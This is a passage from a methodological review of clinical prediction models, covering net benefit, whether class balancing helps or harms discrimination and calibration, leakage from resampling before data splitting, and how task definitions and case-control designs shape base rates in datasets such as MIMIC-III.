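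This reply is weaker when the best strategy changes within the range, as it does for the arrest alert between 5% and 10%. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) points out that averaging over the range gives a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Net benefit is measured in true positives. Multiplying it by (1 − *t*)/*t* converts it to units of false positives without changing which strategy is best at any single threshold. For the arrest alert, the average of the values at 5% and 10% is about −1 true positive per 10,000 patients, which makes the alert look slightly harmful. In units of false positives, the values are +530 and −270, and their average of +130 makes the alert look clearly useful.

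Net benefit is also calculated as if staff act on every flag, which they may not have the capacity to do. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) addresses this with "realized net benefit", the net benefit that remains when resources are limited, for example when an intensive care unit has only three free beds. If the hospital's response team can see only 500 of the 1,070 flagged patients, in no particular order, it reaches about 37 of the 80 who will arrest. At a 5% threshold, the net benefit falls from 28 to 13 per 10,000. Seeing the highest-risk patients first would recover some of the loss. The calculation does not cover alert fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly to true alarms after many false ones.

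The value of a true positive also depends on the treatment, but Vickers and colleagues argue that the threshold already accounts for this. In their example, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, the drug's benefit equals its harm at a heart attack risk of 10%, so that is the threshold. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

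This answer works for a new treatment decision but less well for an alert about something staff may already have noticed. In the 2021 validation of the Epic model, 2,552 patients had sepsis, and the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics. The other true positives still count in full towards net benefit, although the alert probably changed little for them. Vickers and colleagues accept that clinicians may not follow a model's advice and recommend studying how the model affects decisions and patients.

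Estimates of net benefit are also less certain when positives are few. Vickers and colleagues argue that decision-makers should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant, and that confidence intervals mainly help to decide whether more research is needed. With a base rate of 1%, a test set of 1,000 patients has only about 10 arrests. At a 5% threshold, the alert's net benefit is positive if it catches eight of them and slightly negative if it catches five. A hospital that can cheaply collect more data should probably do so before acting on a result based on so few arrests.

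### How often researchers measure patient outcomes

Net benefit estimates what would happen if staff acted on the model. Measuring the actual effect requires a study of patients, and such studies are rare. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study suggesting better outcomes with the Epic model. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert. However, it compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff may have recorded milder cases because they were paying more attention to sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not study mortality.

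The evidence for TREWS, a sepsis alert used at five hospitals, is somewhat better. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Nobody randomised how quickly clinicians responded, so prompt responses may partly reflect clearer cases or better-staffed wards.

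Many researchers don't calculate net benefit either. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, reports that decision curves are still uncommon in that field and that most published machine learning models have not been shown to improve decisions.

Regulatory clearance does not supply the missing evidence on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials and 12 (0.9%) had peer-reviewed publications. Researchers had evaluated only three (0.2%) on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission. Lunde searched one trial registry and one publication database, so the review may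 have missed some studies. It also does not cover software that hospitals use without clearance.

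## Does balancing the training data ever produce a better model?

Balancing the training data has not made logistic regression models rank patients better, and it makes their predicted risks wrong. Support vector machines and random forests sometimes rank patients slightly better after balancing. Some studies report much larger gains, but several of those come from how the researchers tested their models.

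### Logistic regression

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. For each scenario they drew 2,000 training sets. They left one copy of each set unchanged and balanced the others by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They then fitted logistic regression to each copy, with and without a ridge penalty, and tested the models on 100,000 new patients at the original base rate.

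Models trained on unbalanced data always had a median AUROC at least as high as models trained on balanced data. Undersampling often lowered AUROC, especially when the outcome was rare, the training set was small or there were many predictors. The median calibration intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03 without balancing, compared with −4.5 or lower after balancing at a base rate of 1%.

The same pattern appeared in data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours. The models were trained on 2,695 of the women, using age, tumour diameter and number of papillary structures, and tested on the other 674. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for all methods. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. In theory, balancing should shift the intercept by −1.44, because 518 of the training patients had malignant tumours. The balanced models overestimated risk, which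 gave them negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above.

### Other machine learning algorithms

Carriero and colleagues asked the same question about models more flexible than logistic regression. They compared logistic regression with support vector machines, which separate the classes with a boundary; random forests, which average many decision trees; and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. They also included RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, which undersample the majority class during training.

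They simulated 18 scenarios, combining base rates of 50%, 20% or 2% with 8 or 16 predictors and training sets that were half, equal to or double the recommended minimum size. In each scenario they generated 2,000 datasets and tested the models on samples ten times larger than the training sets. The balancing methods were undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, and SMOTE followed by a cleaning step that removes cases whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class.

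At a base rate of 2%, every balancing method improved the AUROC of support vector machines and random forests. Every method lowered it for XGBoost and for the two algorithms that undersample internally. Undersampling made logistic regression worse, and the other methods did not affect it. At a base rate of 20%, the effects were small and went in both directions.

The predicted risks were usually much worse after balancing. At a base rate of 2%, only the models without correction had calibration intercepts centred on 0. The Brier score of logistic regression rose from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19, depending on the balancing method. RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble overestimated risk even when Carriero and colleagues gave them unbalanced data. Their median intercepts at a base rate of 20% were −1.27 and −1.30, close to the −1.39 expected from full balancing.

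The unbalanced models were not always well calibrated either. At a base rate of 2%, the smaller training sets contained only a few dozen positives, and these models' calibration curves varied widely from one simulated dataset to the next. Balancing did not fix this instability, and for support vector machines and XGBoost, the oversampling methods made the curves extremely unstable.

Random forests trained on oversampled data were an exception in the simulations, where they often stayed well calibrated, but not in a test on real patients. Carriero and colleagues used records of 34,098 intensive care patients, 17% of whom died within 90 days of admission. They trained on 976 patients, the recommended minimum, and tested on the rest. Every model trained with a balancing method overestimated risk, including the oversampled random forest. Resampling lowered AUROC for every algorithm except the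 support vector machine, which gained slightly. The random forest trained on unbalanced data had the highest AUROC of all, so there was no reason to balance the data when choosing a model for that hospital.

### Ten clinical datasets

Andersen and colleagues tested whether these results hold across clinical problems. They used ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, including data on diabetes, heart disease, sepsis and intensive care. Their 15 combinations of model and dataset included published models and some newer ones. They retrained these models on the original training data and on data balanced to equal classes by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

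The median change in AUROC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 with SMOTE. The median Brier score was worse by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. AUPRC also fell slightly. Andersen and colleagues give the median fall as 0.1 for oversampling and undersampling, but it is about 0.01 when calculated from the scores they list for individual models.

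Balancing the training data raised AUROC in only one of 45 comparisons, by 0.03. Some losses were larger. SMOTE lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.73 for one model of undiagnosed diabetes, and from 0.73 to 0.62 for a model of cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes.

The algebra predicts a calibration intercept equal to the log-odds of the base rate. The table compares this prediction with the intercepts that Andersen and colleagues measured.

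| Outcome and model | Base rate | Predicted | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Survival in sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.54 | +2.53 | +2.54 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
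| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The sepsis intercepts are positive because survival is both the positive class and the more common one, so balancing made the model underestimate survival and overestimate death.

Undersampling produced nearly the full shift in every row. Oversampling and SMOTE did so for logistic regression, but they shifted some flexible models much less. Liu's tree models also shifted less, but the sepsis model had only three predictors and so had little capacity to avoid the shift. A smaller shift does not mean a better model. For death within 48 hours, SMOTE moved the intercept only to −0.36 but lowered the calibration slope from 0.87 to 0.71.

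The comparison also helps explain why the Brier score for weekly hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes was too high for the stated base rate of 9.6%. Balancing should have shifted the intercept by 2.24 at that rate, but it shifted XGBoost's by only about 0.9. A shift of 0.9 corresponds to a base rate of about 29%, so the training and test data probably contained a much higher proportion of positives than stated.

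### The results in favour of balancing

The only gain in AUROC was in a random forest that predicts hypoglycaemia in intensive care, where 1.85% of 3.66 million blood-glucose readings are positive. Undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but it lowered AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19 and raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118, more than six times the score from predicting a 1.85% risk for every reading.

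Andersen and colleagues suggest that undersampling weakened the influence of the majority class and changed where the trees split the data. Another possible reason is that, with such a rare outcome, every tree may give many readings a risk of exactly 0. The forest averages its trees, so it cannot rank those readings against each other. An undersampled forest would spread them out, which would improve the ranking among low-risk readings but not among the highest-risk ones. This would explain why AUROC rose and AUPRC fell. The gain also fits what Carriero and colleagues found for random forests at a base rate of 2%. With millions of readings, undersampling still leaves a large training set, so it does less harm here than in most clinical datasets.

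Two models were badly calibrated even without balancing. The hypoglycaemia forest had a calibration slope of 0.11, which undersampling improved to 0.56. The logistic regression for cardiovascular death in prediabetes had a Brier score of 0.201 on the original data, although a constant prediction would score about 0.03. Its calibration intercept was −3.30, and full balancing would produce about −3.4 at that base rate. The published model therefore probably already used class weights or something similar, which Andersen and colleagues would have kept because they changed only the resampling in the original code. If so, this comparison shows the effect of balancing a model twice and is weak evidence about balancing an ordinary one.

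Andersen and colleagues tested balancing only to equal class sizes. They point out that milder ratios, such as one positive to four negatives, might distort the predicted risks less and still change what the model learns.

In *Impact of random oversampling and random undersampling*, Yang, Fridgeirsson and colleagues tested milder ratios as well as full balance. They worked with OHDSI, a collaboration that puts health records from many countries into a common format. They drew 100,000 people treated for depression from each of four databases, three of US insurance claims and one of German health records, and predicted 21 outcomes. The median outcome had 84 negatives for each positive, a base rate of about 1.2%. They resampled the training data to 20, 10, 2 or 1 negatives per positive, and trained penalized logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost.

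AUROC did not improve on average at any ratio. For logistic regression and XGBoost, it always changed by less than 0.06 in either direction. Oversampled random forests did worse, and their AUROC tended to fall further as the classes became more equal. Yang and colleagues then tested each model on the other databases, where balancing might have helped by producing more general patterns, and again found no average gain. Overestimation of risk grew as the ratio approached 1 to 1, so a milder ratio did less harm but still brought no benefit.

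### Text and images

All of this evidence comes from tables of patient data. Balancing might matter more for large neural networks that learn from text or images. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, compared several types of data:

- records of intensive care patients, with 14.2 survivors for each death
- sentences from medical case reports, with 9.8 sentences that do not describe a drug's side effect for each one that does
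- bone X-rays, with five normal training images for each abnormal one

They compared no correction with undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE (for the tabular dataset only), class weights and a method that trains neural networks to maximise F1 directly. They chose each model's threshold on separate validation data, so the default cut-off of 0.5 did not put any model at a disadvantage.

Every correction lowered F1 for logistic regression, but some raised it for stronger models. The largest gain was for BERT, a language model, on the sentences, where F1 rose from 0.743 without correction to 0.780 with oversampling and 0.781 with direct F1 training. Class weights raised the F1 of a random forest on the intensive care records from 0.755 to 0.770. Undersampling lowered F1 for all the stronger models, and so did SMOTE wherever Chen and colleagues used it. They recommend oversampling and class weights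 for powerful models.

Balancing looks less useful on AUROC and AUPRC, which cover all thresholds, than on F1, which measures performance at a single threshold. Oversampling lowered BERT's AUROC from 0.970 to 0.953 and its AUPRC from 0.800 to 0.783. Direct F1 training lowered AUPRC to 0.737. Class weights raised BERT's AUPRC to 0.810 and left AUROC about the same, but F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs, and there were only five runs. It is therefore plausible that class weights help large neural networks, but the evidence is weak.

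Chen and colleagues did not measure calibration, so a hospital that needs predicted risks cannot tell from their results what these gains cost.

They describe an image test set with five normal X-rays for each abnormal one, but their figures for one network (sensitivity 0.644, specificity 0.933, accuracy 0.795) are only possible if about 48% of the test images were abnormal. The network's reported precision of 0.898 also fits that share. At the stated ratio, precision would be about 0.66 and F1 would fall from 0.75 to about 0.65. They tested every method on the same images, so this does not bias the comparison between methods, but the precision and F1 scores are too high for the stated ratio.

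### Can recalibration repair the predicted risks?

If recalibration completely removes the damage caused by balancing, researchers could safely balance the training data whenever doing so improves the ranking. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues seem to support this, and Carriero and colleagues seem to contradict it.

Both teams recalibrated their models by adding one constant to every patient's log-odds. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues estimated the constant from the original, unbalanced training data. This returned the median calibration intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in the scenario where undersampling left too few patients to fit ordinary logistic regression. Carriero and colleagues estimated the constant from the test data, which guaranteed an intercept of 0, but still concluded that recalibration often failed to restore calibration.

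The two sets of results are compatible because the teams emphasised different defects. Adding a constant to the log-odds corrects the average risk but cannot change the calibration slope. At a base rate of 2%, oversampling and SMOTE lowered the slope for most of the algorithms that Carriero and colleagues studied, and the slopes stayed lower after recalibration. SMOTE also pushed slopes below 1 in the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, but they mainly reported how recalibration affected the intercept.

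Most of the damage seems to come from the constant shift. After recalibration, all of Carriero and colleagues' models had similar Brier scores. In some scenarios, undersampled support vector machines, undersampled random forests and oversampled random forests were slightly better calibrated than the same algorithms without balancing. Carriero and colleagues ask whether such small gains justify discarding most patients' data.

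Yang and colleagues used larger training sets. After they recalibrated the balanced models to the original class ratios, the calibration plots looked like those of models trained on unbalanced data. The exception was oversampled random forests, which then slightly underestimated risk, probably because oversampling had raised their predictions by less than the recalibration assumed.

Neither van den Goorbergh and colleagues nor Carriero and colleagues tried a recalibration that also adjusts the slope, or one that fits a flexible curve. Either could correct more of the miscalibration that balancing causes if there are enough positives to estimate it. But van den Goorbergh and colleagues note that balancing and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if the balanced model ranks patients better. Otherwise the recalibrated model can at best match one trained without balancing.

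### Why some studies report large gains

One reason balancing can appear to help is the default threshold of 0.5, at which a well-calibrated model of a rare outcome flags almost nobody until balancing raises its predicted risks. *Machine Learning Readmission Risk Modeling*, a case study of children with a readmission rate of 3.7%, reports a very large drop in recall when SMOTE was left out. Lowering the threshold would also have raised recall, so the drop does not show that SMOTE made the model better at ranking patients by risk. The best AUROC with SMOTE was 0.655, within the range of 0.56 to 0.72 that others had reported for adults.

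F1 has the same weakness when the threshold is fixed. *Prediction of hospital readmission of multimorbid patients using machine learning models* uses F1 and AUROC together to compare many ways of resampling the training data, and finds random undersampling the most efficient on all five of its datasets. One of the resulting models, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.625, so a method can come out best in such a comparison even if the model ranks patients poorly.

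A second reason is resampling before splitting the data. In *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* (2015), Blagus and Lusa tested this on simulated data in which 10% of the cases were positive and the predictors were random numbers unrelated to the outcome, so a valid test should give an AUROC of 0.5. They trained decision trees and estimated performance by cross-validation, in which each part of the data in turn serves as the test set for a model trained on the rest.

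The table shows their results for 1,000 cases, 10 variables and two parts.

| Method | AUROC, resampled after splitting | AUROC, resampled before splitting | F1, after | F1, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Oversampling | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| SMOTE, five synthetic positives per real one | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Oversampling before the split made a tree trained on pure noise look useful. Each positive appears about nine times after oversampling. When researchers then split the rows in half at random, a positive in the test half has a more than 99% chance of having an identical copy, with the same label, in the training half. The effect is smaller with SMOTE, but still large, because its synthetic positives are near copies.

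Undersampling creates no copies of records that could end up in both the training and test data, and AUROC stayed at 0.5, which is chance level. F1 still rose from 0.17 to 0.50, because undersampling before the split also balances the test data.

Blagus and Lusa found the same pattern in 16 real classification tasks. For predicting the return of breast cancer from the activity of 1,000 genes in 286 tumours, SMOTE gave an AUROC of 0.54 when they resampled correctly and 0.91 when they resampled first. The error was small in very large datasets and in easy tasks. On a hepatitis dataset, resampling first made oversampling look like the best method, but the correct analysis showed it was the worst.

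The mistake still occurs. A 2024 comparison of models for cardiovascular disease, based on a US health survey, reported an almost perfect nearest-neighbour classifier. The classifier labelled each patient from the two most similar patients in the training data, so copies of test patients there would greatly inflate its score. Other researchers suspected that the team had applied SMOTE and a cleaning step before splitting the data. In *Reply to Eltawil et al* (2026), the team accepts that the near-perfect result was an artefact of the original analysis. When they split the data first and resampled only the training part, the classifier's AUROC was 0.714 and its F1 was 0.27. They maintain that their broader comparison of models still holds.

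### Patients who appear in both training and test data

Patient data can also leak from training to testing without any resampling. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2026) audits its own comparison of balancing methods on 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients. The task was to predict eight diagnoses from the images and health records. The comparison started from a published dataset in which every X-ray of a patient carried the same diagnoses and health-record values, even if the X-rays were taken years apart.

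Bui and colleagues first split the data by X-ray, so most test patients also had X-rays in the training data. Models that used only the health records reached an AUROC of 0.960 and an F2 of 0.791 (F2 is a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight). A lookup table that copied the diagnosis from any earlier X-ray with identical health-record values reached an F2 of 0.788, so the models were mostly recognising patients. When the researchers kept all of each patient's X-rays on the same side of the split, AUROC fell to 0.592 and F2 to 0.280, slightly below the 0.282 from labelling every X-ray as positive.

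Having the same patients in the training and test sets inflated every model's score, but it did not create a gain from balancing. With this flawed split, SMOTE lowered F2 by 0.020 compared with no balancing, perhaps because interpolation blurred the exact values that identified each patient. The flaw did make the choice of method look more meaningful than it was. In the first analysis, the best oversampling method differed by diagnosis, but for every diagnosis all eight options scored within 0.01 of the best.

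Bui and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each model, so balancing could not appear to help merely by making up for a bad default cut-off. When the training and test sets shared no patients, no balancing method improved average F2 by more than 0.01. Balancing worsened the Brier score by 0.02 to 0.08 on average, and by 0.10 to 0.17 for logistic regression.

### The urology readmission study

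Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) make the most striking claim in favour of balancing in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They studied 7,570 patients who had left a urology ward, 10% of whom returned to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. They trained six algorithms on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, SMOTE at several ratios, and ADASYN, a variant of SMOTE. The AUROC of a neural network rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with balancing.

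Welvaars and colleagues say that they set aside 30% of the patients as a test set and resampled only the rest, but also that they calculated performance by cross-validation on each resampled dataset. If performance was calculated that way, the patients used for scoring were resampled too, as the logistic regression results suggest.

| Share of positives after SMOTE | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
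| 10% (original data) | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

AUROC did not change, so the models ranked patients about equally well. On one fixed test set, raising recall from 9% to 72% by flagging more patients should lower precision, because the extra patients have lower risks. Instead, precision rose with the share of positives in the resampled data. At equal class sizes, a recall of 72% and a precision of 71% imply a specificity of about 71%. With the same recall and specificity on the ward, where 10% of patients return, precision would be about 21%.

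The gains in AUROC are also large where a flexible algorithm is trained on synthetic positives, which is the pattern Blagus and Lusa found when they resampled before splitting. SMOTE to equal classes raised the random forest's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.93, and ADASYN raised it to 0.96. Undersampling, which adds no synthetic patients, raised it only to 0.83. Most of the neural network's gain of 0.19 is therefore probably an artefact.

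Undersampling raised the neural network's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.78 and the support vector machine's from 0.68 to 0.74. Random undersampling before a split does not bias AUROC, so these smaller gains may be real, and the support vector machine's gain agrees with what Carriero and colleagues found. But random forests and XGBoost already had an AUROC of 0.82 on the original data.

Welvaars and colleagues acknowledge that balancing made the models overestimate risk, but argue that such a model can still be useful if doctors only need to separate low-risk from high-risk patients, for example to decide who can safely go home. This is a fair point, since a hospital that wants to give extra follow-up to the 50 patients at highest risk needs only a good ranking and can choose the cut-off from its own results. But the argument depends on the balanced model ranking patients better, and the study's evidence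 for that is doubtful. If the ranking is no better, a model trained on the original data can identify high-risk patients just as well and also give doctors a usable risk estimate for each one.

### What the reporting and quality guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI does not forbid balancing. It asks only that researchers explain it and describe any later recalibration. PROBAST+AI, a companion tool published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality of a prediction model and the risk that its reported performance is biased. It also prompts them to consider recalibration when developers have used an imbalance method.

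Following the TRIPOD+AI request would not settle every doubt raised by the studies above. A researcher could accurately report using SMOTE on the training data and then re-estimating the intercept, but the calibration slope could still be wrong. Readers need a calibration plot from data at the natural base rate to check the slope. They also need the numbers of positives and negatives behind each reported score, which would have shown whether the urology models were scored on resampled patients.

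## What counts as the natural base rate?

The same hospital records can have several natural base rates. In one archive of intensive care records from Boston, 2% of examples are positive for death in one published task and 27% in another.

The base rate depends on how the people who build a benchmark define the prediction task. They decide which patients are eligible, which outcome counts, when the model makes its prediction, how far ahead it predicts (the horizon), and whether one case is a patient, an admission or an hour. A test set has the natural base rate for a particular use if it requires the same kind of predictions, about the same kind of patients, as that use.

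### One ward, several base rates

Suppose a ward admits 100 patients for five days each, and five of them deteriorate at the end of the fifth day. A model that makes one prediction per admission has a base rate of 5%. A model that scores the same 100 patients every hour, and predicts deterioration within the next 24 hours, makes 100 × 120 = 12,000 predictions. Each of the five patients who deteriorate has 24 positive hours, which gives 120 positives and a base rate of 1%.

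| Task | Predictions | Positives | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction per admission | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Hourly, 24-hour horizon | 12,000 | 120 | 1% |
| Hourly, 12-hour horizon | 12,000 | 60 | 0.5% |
| Hourly, 48-hour horizon | 12,000 | 240 | 2% |
| Every four hours, 24-hour horizon | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| Hourly, 24-hour horizon, and the other 95 patients stay ten days | 23,400 | 120 | 0.5% |

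Scoring patients less often does not change the base rate, because positives and negatives fall in the same proportion. Longer stays among patients who do well lower the base rate, so a hospital that discharges patients slowly will have a lower hourly base rate than one that has the same patients but discharges them sooner.

The natural base rate is 5% for a model that runs once on arrival and 1% for a model that runs every hour. All 120 positive hours come from five patients, and one patient's consecutive hours are nearly identical, so a confidence interval that treats them as 120 independent cases will be much too narrow.

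*Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) builds both kinds of task from MIMIC-III, the Boston archive. In the mortality task, the model uses the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict once whether the patient will die in hospital. The base rate is 13.23% (2,797 of 21,139 stays). In the decompensation task, the model predicts every hour whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. The base rate is 2.06% (70,696 of 3,431,622 predictions). The paper averages the decompensation scores over all predictions regardless of patient, so someone who stays 20 days counts about ten times as much as someone who stays two.

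The rule for when to predict can affect the base rate as much as the horizon does. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) uses records from a hospital in Bern to predict, every five minutes, whether a patient will develop circulatory or respiratory failure within 12 hours. Predictions for each type of failure are made only when the patient is not already in it. The base rate in the training data is 4.3% for circulatory failure and 38.3% for respiratory failure. Both tasks start from the same stays, but the respiratory task has 5.6 million predictions and the circulatory task has 14.1 million, presumably because many patients were already in respiratory failure for much of their stay and those hours were excluded.

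### Death in MIMIC-III, from 2% to 27%

Rules about which patients to include change the class ratio before any resampling, in both the training and test data. The table shows the base rate of death in MIMIC-III under six definitions.

| Who is included | One case is | Outcome | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | An admission | Death in hospital | 11.5% |
| Adults with only one intensive care stay in the admission | A patient | Death in hospital | 10.9% |
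| The same, if the stay lasted at least 48 hours | A stay | Death in hospital | 13.2% |
| Adults with only one intensive care stay, any length | An hourly prediction | Death within 24 hours | 2.1% |
| Adults with acute heart failure who survived the first three days | A patient | Death in hospital | 7.2% |
| Adults whose first stay lasted at least a day, then a sample of 8,000 | A stay | Death in hospital | 27.0% |

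The 11.5% comes from *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016), which describes the whole archive. Harutyunyan and colleagues excluded patients under 18 and admissions with more than one intensive care stay, which left 42,276 stays. *Using Artificial Neural Network Condensation to Facilitate Adaptation of Machine Learning*, which uses the same cohort, reports 10.9% mortality. For the mortality task, Harutyunyan and colleagues also dropped every stay shorter than 48 hours, which halved the number of stays and raised the base rate to 13.2%. If about 11% of the 42,276 stays ended in death, this exclusion removed roughly 1,900 deaths and 19,000 survivors, since most patients who leave intensive care within two days have recovered.

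A similar rule can instead lower the base rate. *Associations between static and dynamic changes of platelet counts and in-hospital mortality*, a study of heart failure patients in MIMIC-III, excluded 42 people who died within three days of admission but not those who went home early. That left 210 deaths among 2,930 patients. Keeping the 42 would have raised the base rate from 7.2% to about 8.5%.

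Whether an exclusion rule does harm depends on whether staff could apply it when the model runs. At hour 48, a nurse knows which patients are still on the unit, so excluding those who left earlier suits a model that predicts then. On admission, nobody knows who will survive for three days, so a model that predicts at admission but was tested only on patients who survived that long would be used on patients the test left out.

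The 27.0% comes from *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares large language models with conventional machine learning on seven clinical outcomes. Its eligibility rules cannot explain a figure so far above the others. It includes only adults, uses the first intensive care stay in each admission, and excludes stays shorter than one day. In MIMIC-III, a quarter of intensive care stays last up to 1.2 days, so a one-day rule removes less than a quarter of them. Even if it removed a full quarter and no deaths, mortality would rise from 11.5% to only about 15%.

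The 27% mortality rate most likely comes from the sampling step. To limit the cost of querying language models, Wang and colleagues drew 8,000 cases from MIMIC-III and another 8,000 from MIMIC-IV, a newer archive from the same hospital. Mortality is exactly 27.0% in both samples, while the rates of the other six outcomes differ between them. In *CRISP* (2025), a mortality model with the same first author, deaths make up 10.6% of the MIMIC-III stays and 11.6% of the MIMIC-IV stays. Reaching 27% from those rates would require sampling patients who died at about three times the rate of patients who survived.

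Wang and colleagues describe their sampling as stratified random sampling that ensures "proportional representation of positive cases for each label", which most readers would take to mean that the original ratios were kept. They give no reason for the 27% positive rate. Their comparison between language models and other methods is unaffected, since every model is tested on the same patients. But their AUPRC of 0.81 for the best mortality model on MIMIC-III is not comparable with an AUPRC from the original benchmark, where a random ranking would score about 0.13 instead of 0.27.

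Sampling on death also changes the base rates of the other outcomes. Patients who die in hospital cannot be readmitted, so extra deaths lower the base rate of readmission, which is 13.6% in the MIMIC-III sample. If the survivors in the sample are typical, the readmission rate would be nearly 17% at the original death rate. One of the seven outcomes, more than one intensive care stay in the same admission, has a base rate of 17.7% in the sample. It would be 0% in the cohort of Harutyunyan and colleagues, who excluded all such admissions.

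### Choosing the negatives

Removing negatives at random leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUROC the same on average. But many clinical datasets come from case-control studies, in which researchers first collect people with the outcome (cases) and then deliberately choose people without it (controls). *A plea to stop using the case-control design in retrospective database studies* explains that epidemiologists developed this design for situations where data on each person were costly to acquire. That reason mostly disappears when a hospital already has everyone's records.

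Healthy controls are the simplest example. Suppose half of the 9,900 negatives in the cardiac arrest example have minor problems, and the model flags 2% of them. The other half are seriously ill with something else, and it flags 18% of them, so it still flags 10% overall. Suppose also that half of the arrests follow a visible decline, and the model catches 95% of these. The other half are sudden, and it catches 65%. An evaluator now tests the model on different selections of these patients and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the PPV at the correct base rate of 1%.

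| Patients in the test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculated PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 90% | 7.5% |
| All arrests, negatives with minor problems | 80% | 98% | 29% |
| Arrests after a visible decline, negatives with minor problems | 95% | 98% | 32% |

The evaluator used the right base rate but still overestimates the PPV about fourfold, because the specificity was measured on patients in whom the disease was easy to rule out. Diagnostic researchers call this spectrum bias. A test's measured accuracy depends on how severe the disease is in patients who have it, and on what other conditions the remaining patients have. The model's AUROC would be too high as well.

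Real models are also sensitive to the mix of patients. Harutyunyan and colleagues grouped test patients by length of stay and found that their best single-task mortality model performed worse as stays got longer. The model would have scored higher on a benchmark that kept only short stays.

Matched controls hide the value of the predictors used for matching, whereas healthy controls make predictors look more useful than they are. Researchers often choose controls of the same age and sex as the cases so that these factors cannot explain a difference between cases and controls. Suppose 0.1% of 10,000 younger people and 2% of 10,000 older people get a disease. With ten age-matched controls per case, the base rate is 9.1% in both age groups, so a model trained on these data cannot learn that age matters. Adjusting its predictions to the overall base rate of 1.05% gives both age groups the same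 risk, which is about ten times the true risk for the younger people and about half the true risk for the older ones.

### Dates counted back from the diagnosis

A case-control dataset needs a cutoff date for each person, because the model may use only information recorded before that date. Researchers often count back from the event, for example by setting the cutoff three months before a diagnosis. Controls have no event, so researchers give them an arbitrary date or one matched to a case.

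*Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this bias using childbirth, an outcome whose timing is well understood. The study used US insurance claims for 2015 to compare 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December with 30,000 women of similar age and area who did not. Its models were given one month of claims per woman. The case-control design used the month three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls, while the cohort design used January for everyone.

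Models trained and tested on the case-control months performed best. The same models performed much worse when they had to predict from the January claims. Models trained and tested on January claims performed between these two. Every test used equal numbers of women who did and did not give birth, so the base rate cannot explain these differences.

Most of the collapse came from missed births. Women who gave birth in October, November or December were barely pregnant in January, if at all, and the case-control models, which had learned to recognise late pregnancy, confidently classed them as controls. These models could predict a birth three months ahead only because their data had been selected from three months before each birth. A recurrent neural network, which reads the claims in sequence, beat logistic regression on the case-control test but did worse on January claims, because the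 more powerful method had learned the artificial task more thoroughly.

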